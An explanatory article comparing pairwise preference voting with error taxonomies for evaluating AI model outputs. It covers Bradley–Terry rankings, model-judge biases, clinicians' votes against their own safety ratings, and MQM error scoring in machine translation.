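# Error taxonomies and pairwise preference as ways of evaluating model outputs

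## Choosing the better answer and naming what is wrong with it

People who evaluate AI models' answers mostly use one of two methods. In pairwise preference, an evaluator reads two answers to the same request and decides which is better overall, sometimes with the option of a tie. In diagnosis, an evaluator reads an answer and identifies its errors using an error taxonomy, a fixed list of defined error types. These types are meant to be atomic, meaning that each names a single fault that needs no further splitting. Preferences can be combined into a ranking of models, which makes them well suited to leaderboards, while diagnoses can be combined into a count of faults.

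In an invented example, a blind pedestrian points a phone down the pavement and asks an assistant, "Is the path ahead clear?" A bicycle is leaning against a wall three metres ahead, on the left. Model A replies that there is a bicycle three metres ahead on the right and that the user should keep left. Model B describes the weather, the shopfronts and the paving before it correctly says that the bicycle is on the left and advises keeping right. A rater who only has to choose the better answer may well pick A, because it is short and answers the question at once, and the record would show only that choice. A rater with a taxonomy would mark A for a spatial error and B for redundant output, and might also rate the severity of each error, meaning how much harm or loss of quality it causes. A's error is far more severe because it sends the user into the bicycle, while B's only wastes a few seconds.

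*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods to test models that evaluate assistance for blind and low-vision users. In the preference prompt, the model receives the images, the question and two responses, and must answer "A", "B" or "Tie". In the diagnosis prompt, it receives one response and must give at most two codes from a list of twelve error types, with the most severe first.

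The evaluator in that test is a model judge, a language or vision-language model that evaluates other models' answers. Researchers can test a judge's preferences by comparing them with human votes. To test its diagnoses, they need answers whose errors they already know, so they take a reference answer, which they treat as correct, and write an error of a chosen type into it. Diagnostic accuracy is the share of these answers for which the judge names the right type. The chance level, the score that guessing would earn, depends on the scoring rules. Guessing is right half the time when the judge chooses between two answers, but only one time in twelve when it names one of twelve error types. If the judge may name two types and gets credit when either is right, the chance level rises to one in six.

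Preferences have their own weakness, position bias, which is a judge's tendency to favour the first answer, or the second, regardless of content. The standard check is to show every pair in both orders. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, ran this check on six small judges and found the bias mostly where the two items were close in quality. On school texts that teachers had ranked for readability, GPT-5.4-mini kept its choice after the swap in 96% of the pairs furthest apart, but in only 66% of the closest.

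Raw agreement between two raters can look high because both give the same verdict most of the time, so researchers usually correct for chance. Cohen's kappa takes the share of items on which two raters agree, subtracts the share expected by chance from how often each rater gives each verdict, and rescales the result so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters and for ordered scales, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Both statistics can still be misread. Raw agreement and kappa both shift when judges call ties at very different rates, according to *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model responses. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), which studied ratings rather than pairs, shows that one overall figure can hide low agreement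 on many items. Six people scored how well developers' notes on code changes described those changes, and on nearly half the notes their alpha was only 0.24 to 0.40.

### Bradley–Terry scores

A vote orders two answers. To order a dozen models from thousands of votes, leaderboards commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each model $i$ has a strength $\beta_i$, and the probability that it beats model $j$ is

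$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The results usually appear on a scale like chess's Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. For example, *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from users who had uploaded their own data. They compared two complete analyses of it without knowing which model wrote which. Claude Opus 5 came first, 133 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which corresponds to odds of about 2.15 to 1.

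Only the difference $\beta_i - \beta_j$ enters the formula. Adding a constant $c$ to every strength leaves every predicted probability unchanged, since $(\beta_i + c) - (\beta_j + c) = \beta_i - \beta_j$, so votes cannot determine $c$. Sun and colleagues set it by convention, requiring the strengths to sum to zero and centring the scale at 1,500. The average score on their board is therefore 1,500 regardless of how good the models are.

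Because pairwise scores are relative, they don't reveal an error that weakens every model equally. Suppose every assistant for blind users fails to mention kerbs, and the omission lowers each one's strength by the same amount. The scores are the same as they would be if all of them mentioned kerbs. The omission becomes visible only when one model stops making it, and then it appears as that model's gain. A count of errors, by contrast, has a true zero, so if every model omits the kerb in 30 answers out of 100, the count is 30 for each.

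### How a preference can hide a failure

The better of two answers may still be a bad one. Some voting sites let users call a tie or mark both answers as bad, but analysts often drop those votes before they fit the scores. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, used a public release of votes and kept only those with a winner, which removed about 27% of the comparisons still in their sample. Keeping ties would not fully solve the problem, because a tie can mean two strong answers or two weak ones, according to Arena, the company whose site collected the votes.

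It is hard to tell from votes how often both answers contain an error, but in July 2026 Arena also published an audit of over two million claims from answers on its site. In ordinary text conversations, 87% of the checkable claims were true, and models made about five such claims per response. If false claims occurred independently, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim, and about a quarter of pairs would have one in both answers. False claims probably cluster in hard questions, which would lower the share of answers containing one, but voters must still often be choosing between two flawed answers.

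Raters may also prefer an answer for its visible strengths because they miss its errors. They can easily see that an answer is long-winded, but they will notice a confusion of left and right only if they compare the answer with the scene, and a false date only if they look it up. Arena found human preference and factual accuracy "largely orthogonal", with a weak positive correlation between them. It observes that a long answer full of facts may seem comprehensive and win the vote while introducing mistakes. Sun and colleagues isolated 37 comparisons in which three model judges agreed that one report had the better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of them. This result is suggestive at best, because the sample is small and models judged correctness.

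Even raters who notice the same things may weigh them differently. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared human raters on 23 cases and found that pairs of raters agreed on 246 of 396 overall verdicts (62%), but on 1,003 of 1,087 comparisons of a single attribute (92%). The study classed 21 of the 23 as disagreement cases, which lowers the first figure. Still, on those cases raters largely saw the same qualities in the answers but disagreed about which answer was better. A vote that records only the overall verdict leaves out the attribute judgments they mostly agreed on.

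Averaging over questions can also hide a grave error if it is rare, even when raters always penalize it. Suppose two models are equal except that one gives dangerous advice in one answer out of every hundred, and raters catch it every time. That model wins 49.5 comparisons in a hundred instead of 50, a gap of about 3.5 points on the Elo scale. Arena treats models within 5 points of each other as statistically indistinguishable.

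### A worked example

In this invented example, models A and B from the pavement scene each answer 100 questions. A makes a spatial error on 10 and B is long-winded on 40. The two faults are independent and occur together on 4 questions. Raters always prefer A when B is long-winded. On the other 60 questions, A makes 6 errors, and raters notice 3 of them and choose B in those cases. On the remaining 57 questions, their choices split evenly.

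| Questions | Number | Won by A | Won by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B long-winded | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| B concise, A's error noticed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B concise, A's error unnoticed | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B concise, A correct | 54 | 27 | 27 |
| Total | 100 | 68.5 | 31.5 |

A wins by 68.5 to 31.5, even though a tenth of its answers are wrong about where things are. Its lead in Elo points is $400 \log_{10}(68.5/31.5)$, or about 135, almost exactly the gap between first and second place on DSArena.

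A's errors have barely lowered its score. If its developers removed all ten, A would win 70 to 30 and lead by 147 points, a gain of 12. More attentive raters would also make little difference. If they caught every error on the 60 questions where B is concise, A would still win 67 to 33 and lead by 123 points. On the ten questions where A is wrong, it still gets 5.5 wins, four because B was long-winded and 1.5 from even splits on questions where nobody saw the error.

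A diagnosis of the same 200 answers would list 10 spatial errors for model A and 40 redundant outputs for model B. The developers of both models would know what to repair, but choosing between the models also requires weighing one fault against the other. B is better only if a spatial error is more than four times as bad as a redundant output. That seems clear enough for a blind pedestrian, but it is a judgment about severity, which the counts don't include.

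### What each method costs

The first advantage of pairwise preference is speed. In Han and Kim's data, among the 23 pairs of systems where voters favoured one by at least 60 to 40, a sample of 25 votes was enough to identify the favoured system reliably for 15 pairs, and 50 votes were enough for another seven. Voters need no training or definitions. The method also needs no reference answer, which matters for requests such as data analysis that allow many sound approaches.

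Pairwise preferences also reflect qualities that nobody thought to list. In one DSArena comparison, on health expenditure, the winning analysis earned credit for going beyond a single pooled regression and fitting separate models for each country. An error taxonomy may have no entry for that, since an analysis that stops at the pooled regression is less good but not necessarily mistaken.

To learn why users voted as they did, Sun and colleagues let them add tags such as "More accurate", "More complete" or "Better charts". The overall ranking combined different strengths. GPT-5.6 Sol led among votes tagged for accuracy, and Claude Opus 5 led among those tagged for completeness. But apart from the free-text "Other", every tag names a strength of the winning answer, so a user who picks the more complete of two analyses has no specific tag for an error in it.

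Error taxonomies take more work than pairwise preference, where they are also weaker in other ways, because someone has to compare each answer with the scene or the facts and then consider every entry on the list. A fault without an entry either goes unrecorded or ends up under the nearest heading. Raters can also disagree about which label applies. For example, Model A put the bicycle on the wrong side and told the user to walk towards it. One careful rater may call that a spatial error, another unsafe advice, and a third both. A scoring rule that accepts only one label will mark some of them wrong for a defensible reading.

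Arena's fact-checking is a compromise between the two methods, because it compares answers in pairs but checks them for only one type of error, falsehood. Software extracts the checkable claims from both answers, search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and the answer with the higher average wins a "factuality battle". Arena then fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores to the human votes and the factuality battles together, giving the battles a default weight of 25%. This lowers the score of a model that is less truthful than its rivals. But the scores reflect only differences between models, so a rate of falsehood common to all of them cancels out and is visible only in the plain figure of 87%.

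### How far model judges agree with human voters

Much evaluation now uses a model judge instead of a human voter, partly because of an early result. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. Figures from late 2026 are lower. Three judges matched the user's vote on 66 to 67% of 500 DSArena pairs, where chance would give 50%. According to Han and Kim's summary, Arena had twelve models judge 1,460 recent comparisons, and even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Arena also reports that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. These results don't necessarily mean that judges have got worse, since the tasks differ and the answers in each pair become harder to tell apart as models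 improve.

In a November 2026 study, Han and Kim tested how changing the judge affects a ranking. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and had five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google re-judge 4,000 comparisons among nine systems, each in both orders. They counted a verdict as a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order. The median kappa with the human votes was 0.22, ranging from 0.05 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.30 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Ties made up 12 to 22% of each judge's verdicts, and all of them counted as disagreements because the sample contained no human ties. The kappa values therefore somewhat understate how well the judges agreed with the human votes.

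The rankings are a fairer test, and they too depended on the judge. Han and Kim measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. They had predicted a median above 0.8, but it was 0.67, and individual judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Two cheap models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite, came closest to the voters, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did less well. Luna came last, possibly because it ran with its reasoning switched off.

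Han and Kim found that adding a second judge from another company gives limited protection against a judge's mistakes. On the 23 pairs of systems where voters had a clear favourite, Haiku and Flash-Lite each identified it 22 times and missed the same one. Luna reached a firm conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Requiring a second judge to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes but left a conclusion for only eight pairs. All three cheap judges disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. Shared bias or careless voters could explain the difference, and one vote per comparison is not enough to tell which.

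A judge's rate of agreement with humans on single pairs does not by itself determine how accurate its final ranking is, for a reason that Brocai and Becker draw from the Bradley–Terry formula. A flipped verdict matters little when two models are nearly equal in strength, because the formula then predicts close to a coin toss, but it is strong evidence that the judge has erred when their strengths are far apart. In their simulation, judges that all agreed with humans on exactly 60% of pairs produced rankings of very different quality, depending on which pairs they disagreed on.

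A model trained on enough votes can predict preferences quite well. Arena trained one on millions of votes, and it predicts new votes 8 to 10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5. Its rankings of newly released models correlate above 0.98 with those from live voting. But such a model learns only from votes, and in the invented comparison above, a judge that always agreed with the raters would pick A on more than half of the questions that A got wrong.

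## Clinicians' preferences compared with their own safety ratings

Testing whether real raters overlook errors as the invented ones did requires both an overall score and a list of errors for each text. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, collected both for 900 texts. Four language models and some human writers produced the texts, each of which summarized a news article, described a product or explained how to do something. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. A separate group checked for ten types of error: harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, acting outside a chatbot's role, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresentation of the request, and self-contradiction.

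### What an overall score leaves out

Hosking and colleagues then used regression to estimate how many points each type of error takes off the overall score. They used the Lasso, which penalizes nonzero weights and so sets weak ones to zero. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresentation of the request had much smaller ones.

The Lasso may have dropped four error types because they were rare, so their missing weights don't show that raters ignore harm or bad grammar. In its usual form, with a penalty $\alpha$, the Lasso shrinks the weight of an error that occurs in a share $p$ of the texts by roughly $\alpha / (p(1-p))$ points. The penalty here was 0.01, so an error in 1% of the texts had to lower the score by about a full point to get a nonzero weight, and the four dropped types were about that rare or rarer. Crowdworkers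 marked factual errors in 6% of the texts, where the shrinkage is only about 0.2 points, so the penalty does not explain why factual errors weighed so little.

*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in people's votes on 5,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled the properties of each summary, and a Bradley–Terry model then ranked the properties, treating every property of the winning summary as having beaten every property of the losing one. Serving the same purpose as the original post ranked first. Having no invented facts ranked only seventh, but having many ranked last. Raters apparently penalized summaries with many invented facts but gave only moderate credit to those with none.

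A small weight for factual errors could mean that raters care little about facts or that they fail to notice the errors. The second experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that missed errors are a large part of the explanation. They had five models write 1,500 new texts, some under a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked the errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and the three researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused the request.

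| Hidden instruction | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive texts, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers checked about 60 texts per style and knew what they were testing for, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, the crowdworkers missed most of the errors even in texts written without special instructions. Overall scores also rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although this may be because good answers sound more assured.

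### How an overall impression leaks into error labels

An error taxonomy is supposed to separate one fault from another, and an attention check used by Hosking and colleagues tested whether raters do this. They sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different request. The instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request, so a correct recipe for sloe gin should still count as correct under a question about kettles. Raters correctly marked the mismatched answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often for factual errors and self-contradiction. They did not mark them more often for repetition, refusal or formatting.

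The researchers suspect that raters first form an impression of the whole answer and then find errors to match it. This is known as a halo effect in the study of essay marking. Checking for errors also influences the overall score. Scores from crowdworkers who rated the answer after checking for errors correlated more closely with the errors than scores from people who had never seen the error list.

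The size of the halo effect is hard to estimate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay scoring as the correlation that remains between a rater's scores for different traits after controlling for essay quality. For the same human raters, the correlation was between 0.00 and 0.26 under one calibration and between 0.36 and 0.59 under another. The study found no credible evidence that model judges show a larger halo effect than trained human raters, but it describes the question as unresolved.

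### Votes and ratings from the same clinicians

Crowdworkers may miss errors because they lack expertise, so the next step is to test experts. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) used data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare two models' answers to a medical question without knowing which models wrote them. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries cast 26,804 votes on answers from 13 models. They also rated answers on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, from −2 (a severe failure) to +2 (a strong answer), with −1 meaning a notable problem that could mislead. These ratings show how bad an answer is on one criterion without naming the error, but they can be used to compare what clinicians chose with what they thought was safe.

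For each vote and each criterion $k$, the researchers subtracted the rejected answer's rating from that of the chosen answer:

$$\Delta_k = s_k(\text{chosen}) - s_k(\text{rejected}).$$

The safety contradiction rate is the share of votes in which $\Delta_k$ is below zero, meaning the clinician chose the answer they had rated worse. The safety non-informativeness rate is the share in which $\Delta_k$ is zero or less, so it also includes ties. Elhassan and colleagues calculated both rates on the 5,168 votes with the necessary ratings, about a fifth of the total.

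| Criterion | Contradiction rate | Ties | Non-informativeness rate | Chosen answer rated better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 39.0% | 61.0% |
| Uncertainty management | 4.0% | 41.3% | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 41.5% | 58.5% |

The non-informativeness rates that the paper stresses consist almost entirely of ties. If a clinician thinks two answers are equally harmless and picks the clearer one, the vote gives no information about safety because the clinician saw no difference in it. The paper correctly concludes that preference "does not simply recover" the clinician's own view of safety, but when the two answers did differ on harmlessness, clinicians chose the one they rated as safer in 93% of votes. For accuracy, the figure is 97%. Only 19.8% of votes went to an answer with no advantage on any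 of the four criteria.

A tied rating, like a tied vote, can mean that both answers were good or that both were dangerous, and the published rates don't separate the two cases. However, no individual model in the study failed on harmlessness in more than 18% of its ratings. If that also holds for these votes, most ties on harmlessness must be between two acceptable answers.

The halo effect is a reason to treat the 93% with caution. The same clinician voted and rated, so liking one answer overall may have raised its safety rating. Ratings from a second clinician would be a stricter test, but clinicians often disagree about safety. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, selected 576 of the platform's answer pairs where all the reviewing clinicians had agreed which answer was better overall. The clinicians' kappa on which answer was safer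 was only 0.306. A model judge agreed with the clinicians on safety about as well as they agreed with each other (0.311), and much better on the other four criteria (0.574 to 0.606).

### What predicts a clinician's vote

Elhassan and colleagues also used logistic regression to predict each vote from the differences between the two answers. One model used only the clinician's ratings of accuracy and harmlessness, which they call the true safety signal. Another used phrases that indicate a refusal or an escalation. A third used the surface signal, their term for the answer's length together with the clinician's ratings of its clarity and completeness.

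The measure of fit was McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ell}{\ell_0},$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the votes under the fitted model and $\ell_0$ is their log-likelihood under a model with no information. The researchers entered each vote twice, the second time with the answers swapped, so the uninformed model gives either answer a probability of one half. It follows that a fitted model gives the clinician's actual choice a typical probability (a geometric mean) of $0.5^{\,1-R^2}$, which is easier to interpret.

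| Information used | Pseudo-$R^2$ | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

The difference between 73% and 75% is small, and the paper gives no margin of error for it, yet its heading for this result is that surface features "outweigh" the safety signal. More importantly, the two groups of features share much of the information that predicts a vote. Their separate pseudo-$R^2$ values add up to about 1.14, but the maximum is 1 and the combined model reaches only 0.731. This overlap would be expected if accurate answers also tend to be complete, or if a halo effect raises all the ratings together.

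Calling completeness a surface feature is also questionable, because an answer that leaves out a warning sign may be dangerous. Since length, clarity and completeness are all in one group, the regression can't show how much clinicians reward length alone. The surface group's share of the two also varied by specialty, at 66% in urology, 58% in surgery and 54% in internal medicine.

Refusals barely predicted clinicians' votes in this study, although they had the largest weight in the 2023 study. They made up only about 1.5 to 5% of the answers, depending on how this study grouped them, so they could affect few votes. The weak result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians mind refusals less.

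### From single votes to a ranking of models

The safest models do not tend to win in the ranking, even if clinicians nearly always choose the answer they rate as safer when the two ratings differ. In the table, a failure is a rating of −1 or −2, and an asterisk marks models that also had to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
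|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash* | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% |
| Pixtral Large* | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet* | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-VL Max* | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
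| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o* | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The model that clinicians liked best also had the highest rate of harmlessness failures. Elhassan and colleagues contrast its 18.0% with the 7.2% of "a more conservative model". That model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranked second in preference. The gap of 0.09 between their preference scores means that clinicians would choose the first over the second only about 52% of the time, and the confidence intervals overlap. The comparison shows that the most preferred model is not necessarily the safest, but it does not show that clinicians' votes lower the ranking of safer models.

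A correlation across all the models would be better evidence. The paper's figure gives a Pearson correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, and a rank correlation of −0.64. Calculated from the twelve rows above, both are about −0.06. The printed values are about ten times as large, so a decimal point may be misplaced, or the figure may use somewhat different data. If −0.61 is right and refers to preference scores, the preferred models tended to fail less often, contrary to the paper's argument. A value near zero fits the argument better, but with only twelve models the 95% interval around −0.06 runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, which is too wide to settle the matter.

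Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile. According to the text, some of the most preferred models have negative average ratings, but the only negative average in the table is Qwen-VL Max's for accuracy. In a separate analysis, the harmlessness failure rate is 22% on shorter cases and 37% on longer ones. No model in the main table exceeds 18%, so the two analyses must cover different sets of ratings.

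The ranking is hard to interpret mainly because the models answered different questions, as Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge. The questions varied widely in difficulty. Clinicians gave a failing rating for accuracy or harmlessness to 89.9% of the answers about ECGs and 38.2% of those in pathology, compared with 3.6% in reproductive health and 0.5% in endocrinology. General surgery had no failures, but only 41 answers. All five models that interpreted ECGs had higher accuracy failure rates than any of the seven that did not.

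Suppose two equally good models answer only pathology and reproductive health questions, where the harmlessness failure rates were 31.2% and 1.4%. If the first model gets 55% of its questions from pathology, it will fail 17.8% of the time. If the second gets 20% from pathology, it will fail 7.4% of the time. This difference of 10.4 percentage points, due entirely to the mix of questions, is nearly as large as the gap between the top two models in the table.

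Preference scores are less vulnerable to this problem because each vote compares two answers to the same question. A hard case may make both answers worse without favouring either model, but a model that receives more hard cases may have a higher failure rate. Preference scores and failure rates could therefore diverge even if clinicians always voted for the safer answer. A fair test would compare failure rates on questions that both models had answered. Leaving out the models that interpreted ECGs partly addresses the problem, but the resulting correlation of about 0.2 across the remaining seven models is also too uncertain to mean much.

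The study shows that a preference ranking leaves out information a hospital would need. The top model's score of 0.82 does not reveal that clinicians found a harmlessness failure in almost one rating in five, and a single average failure rate would hide the near-total breakdown on ECGs. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about newer ones.

### Reversing votes that ratings contradict

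Elhassan and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted ranking. They reverse a clinician's vote for answer A over B if that clinician rated B higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refit the Bradley–Terry scores. They report that several of the more conservative models moved up and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down.

The rule would reverse between 4.0% and 6.1% of the votes with ratings, based on the contradiction rates for the two criteria. That can be enough to reorder models with similar vote counts. For example, if A leads B by 52 votes to 48 and the ratings contradict four of A's wins but none of B's, B ends up ahead by 52 to 48.

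As described, the rule reverses the clinician's vote whenever one answer is safer and the other is more accurate, because the rejected answer is always better on one criterion. A rule that gave harmlessness priority over accuracy would avoid this. But neither rule adjusts for ties, so a vote between two equally dangerous answers still counts as an ordinary win. The paper also recommends publishing failure rates separately for each criterion and specialty, which deals with that case directly.

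### How much length matters

In the MOOVE data, winning answers were longer than losing ones. Elhassan and colleagues describe this as a verbosity bias, but a longer answer may also win because it contains something useful. Several studies have tried to separate the effect of length from that of useful content.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who asked models their own questions. The preferred answers were again longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. To allow for style, the researchers added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

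$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j + \gamma \cdot d)}}.$$

Here $d$ lists the differences between the two answers in length, headings, lists, bold text and citations, and $\gamma$ contains the weight of each. Bold text made an answer more likely to be preferred, and lists made it less likely. Length had no statistically significant effect of its own, although the interval around its weight includes modest effects. Scores with and without the adjustment correlated at 0.96, so adjusting for style changed the ranking little overall, although the leading model fell to third.

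Clinicians explained 153 of these votes. About a third of the explanations mentioned depth and detail, about a fifth mentioned accuracy, and a tenth mentioned references. This suggests that the clinicians liked long answers mostly for their content. It doesn't show that the details were correct, and Wu and colleagues warn that their method could favour answers that are persuasive but wrong.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger role for length. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers judged the results. When the lawyers compared two documents, they favoured the one of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents one at a time against a detailed list of criteria, the document of higher intended quality came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half, and each evaluation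 took more than twice as long. As with the clinicians' ratings, many criteria did not separate the answers, and the two documents scored the same on about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria.

The better documents were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues generated new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the excellent ones, and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. If being longer helps an excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, as they assumed, length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the excellent document. A share above one half means that the excellent document lost more often than it won when it was the shorter one. Some preference for length may be reasonable, because thorough legal work takes space, but in these pairs the model had written the longer documents to a lower standard.

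Length also affects scores based on criteria. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained a medical model that scored 49.3% on a test with criteria written by physicians, up from 39.4% for the model they started with. Adjusting for length lowered the scores to 40.3% and 35.7%, which cut the gain by more than half.

Model judges show a similar tendency. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four judges, one of which had also written summaries, then compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, though winner and loser differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. When the researchers had the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, the longer one won 57% of the time.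 The judges were still unreliable. Between 24% and 53% of verdicts changed when the two summaries swapped places, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

The 74% does not measure bias alone, because the study had no human votes and a longer summary may cover more of the article. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, comes closer to isolating it by looking at pairs that human annotators had called a tie. When a judge picked a winner in these pairs, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, with rates from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than the human annotators did, while the small models Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them slightly less than the annotators did.

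## Marking errors and comparing versions in machine translation

The clinicians on MOOVE rated answers without naming the errors in them. Finding out what error labels add to a preference requires the same people to judge the same texts both ways. Researchers have run such a comparison in machine translation, which already had a detailed error taxonomy and professionals trained to use it.

### From marked errors to a score

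The taxonomy is part of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that grew out of two EU research projects between 2012 and 2018. An annotator highlights the faulty words in a translation and records the error's category and severity. Fixed weights convert these marks into a score. The commonly used weights come from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), which sorts errors into five main categories.

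| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Content that the translation distorts, adds, omits or leaves untranslated |
| Fluency | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, register, inconsistency, garbled characters |
| Terminology | Terms that are non-standard, don't suit the context or vary within the text |
| Style | Awkward phrasing |
| Locale convention | Wrong formats for dates, times, names, addresses, currencies and phone numbers |

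Annotators judge one segment at a time, usually a sentence or a short passage. If a segment is too garbled for them to identify separate errors, they label the whole segment a non-translation.

Severity is independent of category. A major error may confuse or mislead readers, because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't mislead. A segment with $M$ major errors, $p$ minor punctuation errors and $m$ other minor errors scores

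$$5M + m + 0.1p.$$

A non-translation scores 25, which is also the highest score a segment can get from separate errors, since annotators mark no more than five per segment. A system's score is the average over all segments and annotators, and lower is better.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the scoring with two translations of a Chinese news report on tourism in Singapore. One refers to "the new crown epidemic", a literal translation of the Chinese abbreviation for the novel coronavirus.

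| Translation | Marked words | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "new crown" | Accuracy (mistranslation) | Major | 5 |
| 1 | "Return to" | Fluency (grammar) | Minor | 1 |
| 2 | "full-year" | Style (unnatural) | Minor | 1 |
| 2 | "up" | Style (unnatural) | Minor | 1 |
| 2 | "pre-coronavirus" | Accuracy (mistranslation) | Minor | 1 |

Translation 1 scores 6 and translation 2 scores 3, so the version with fewer errors gets the worse score. With a weight of 2 for major errors they would tie, and with a weight of 1 the order would reverse. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences among systems. Because they chose it on these statistical grounds, the weight does not measure how much a major error harms readers.

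The score also depends on what annotators notice. The Chinese text gives its amounts in Singapore dollars, but translation 2 has only "$", and this isn't marked as an error in the example. An annotator who thought readers would read the amounts as US dollars could add a major error. Translation 2 would then score 8 and become the worse of the two.

MQM has a rule for errors that fit more than one label. If the same words contain several errors, the annotator marks only the most severe. If the errors are equally severe, the annotator uses whichever matching category comes first in the list, so accuracy takes precedence over fluency. This makes labels more consistent, but it leaves the other errors unrecorded.

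### How the field came to mark errors

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has changed its official method for evaluating translations several times. From 2008 to 2016, its raters ranked translations of the same text against each other. In 2017 it adopted scores from 0 to 100, partly because earlier research had found raters more consistent on a continuous scale than on a five-point one. But as systems improved, these scores became less trustworthy, especially when the raters were not professional translators.

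Freitag and colleagues had professional translators apply MQM to output from WMT's 2020 evaluation. One of the ten English–German entries was a human translation made by paraphrasing an existing translation as freely as possible. WMT's raters had ranked it last, but the professionals ranked it third, behind two other human translations. In Chinese–English, WMT's raters had ranked a human translation last of nine, while the professionals ranked both human translations above every machine translation.

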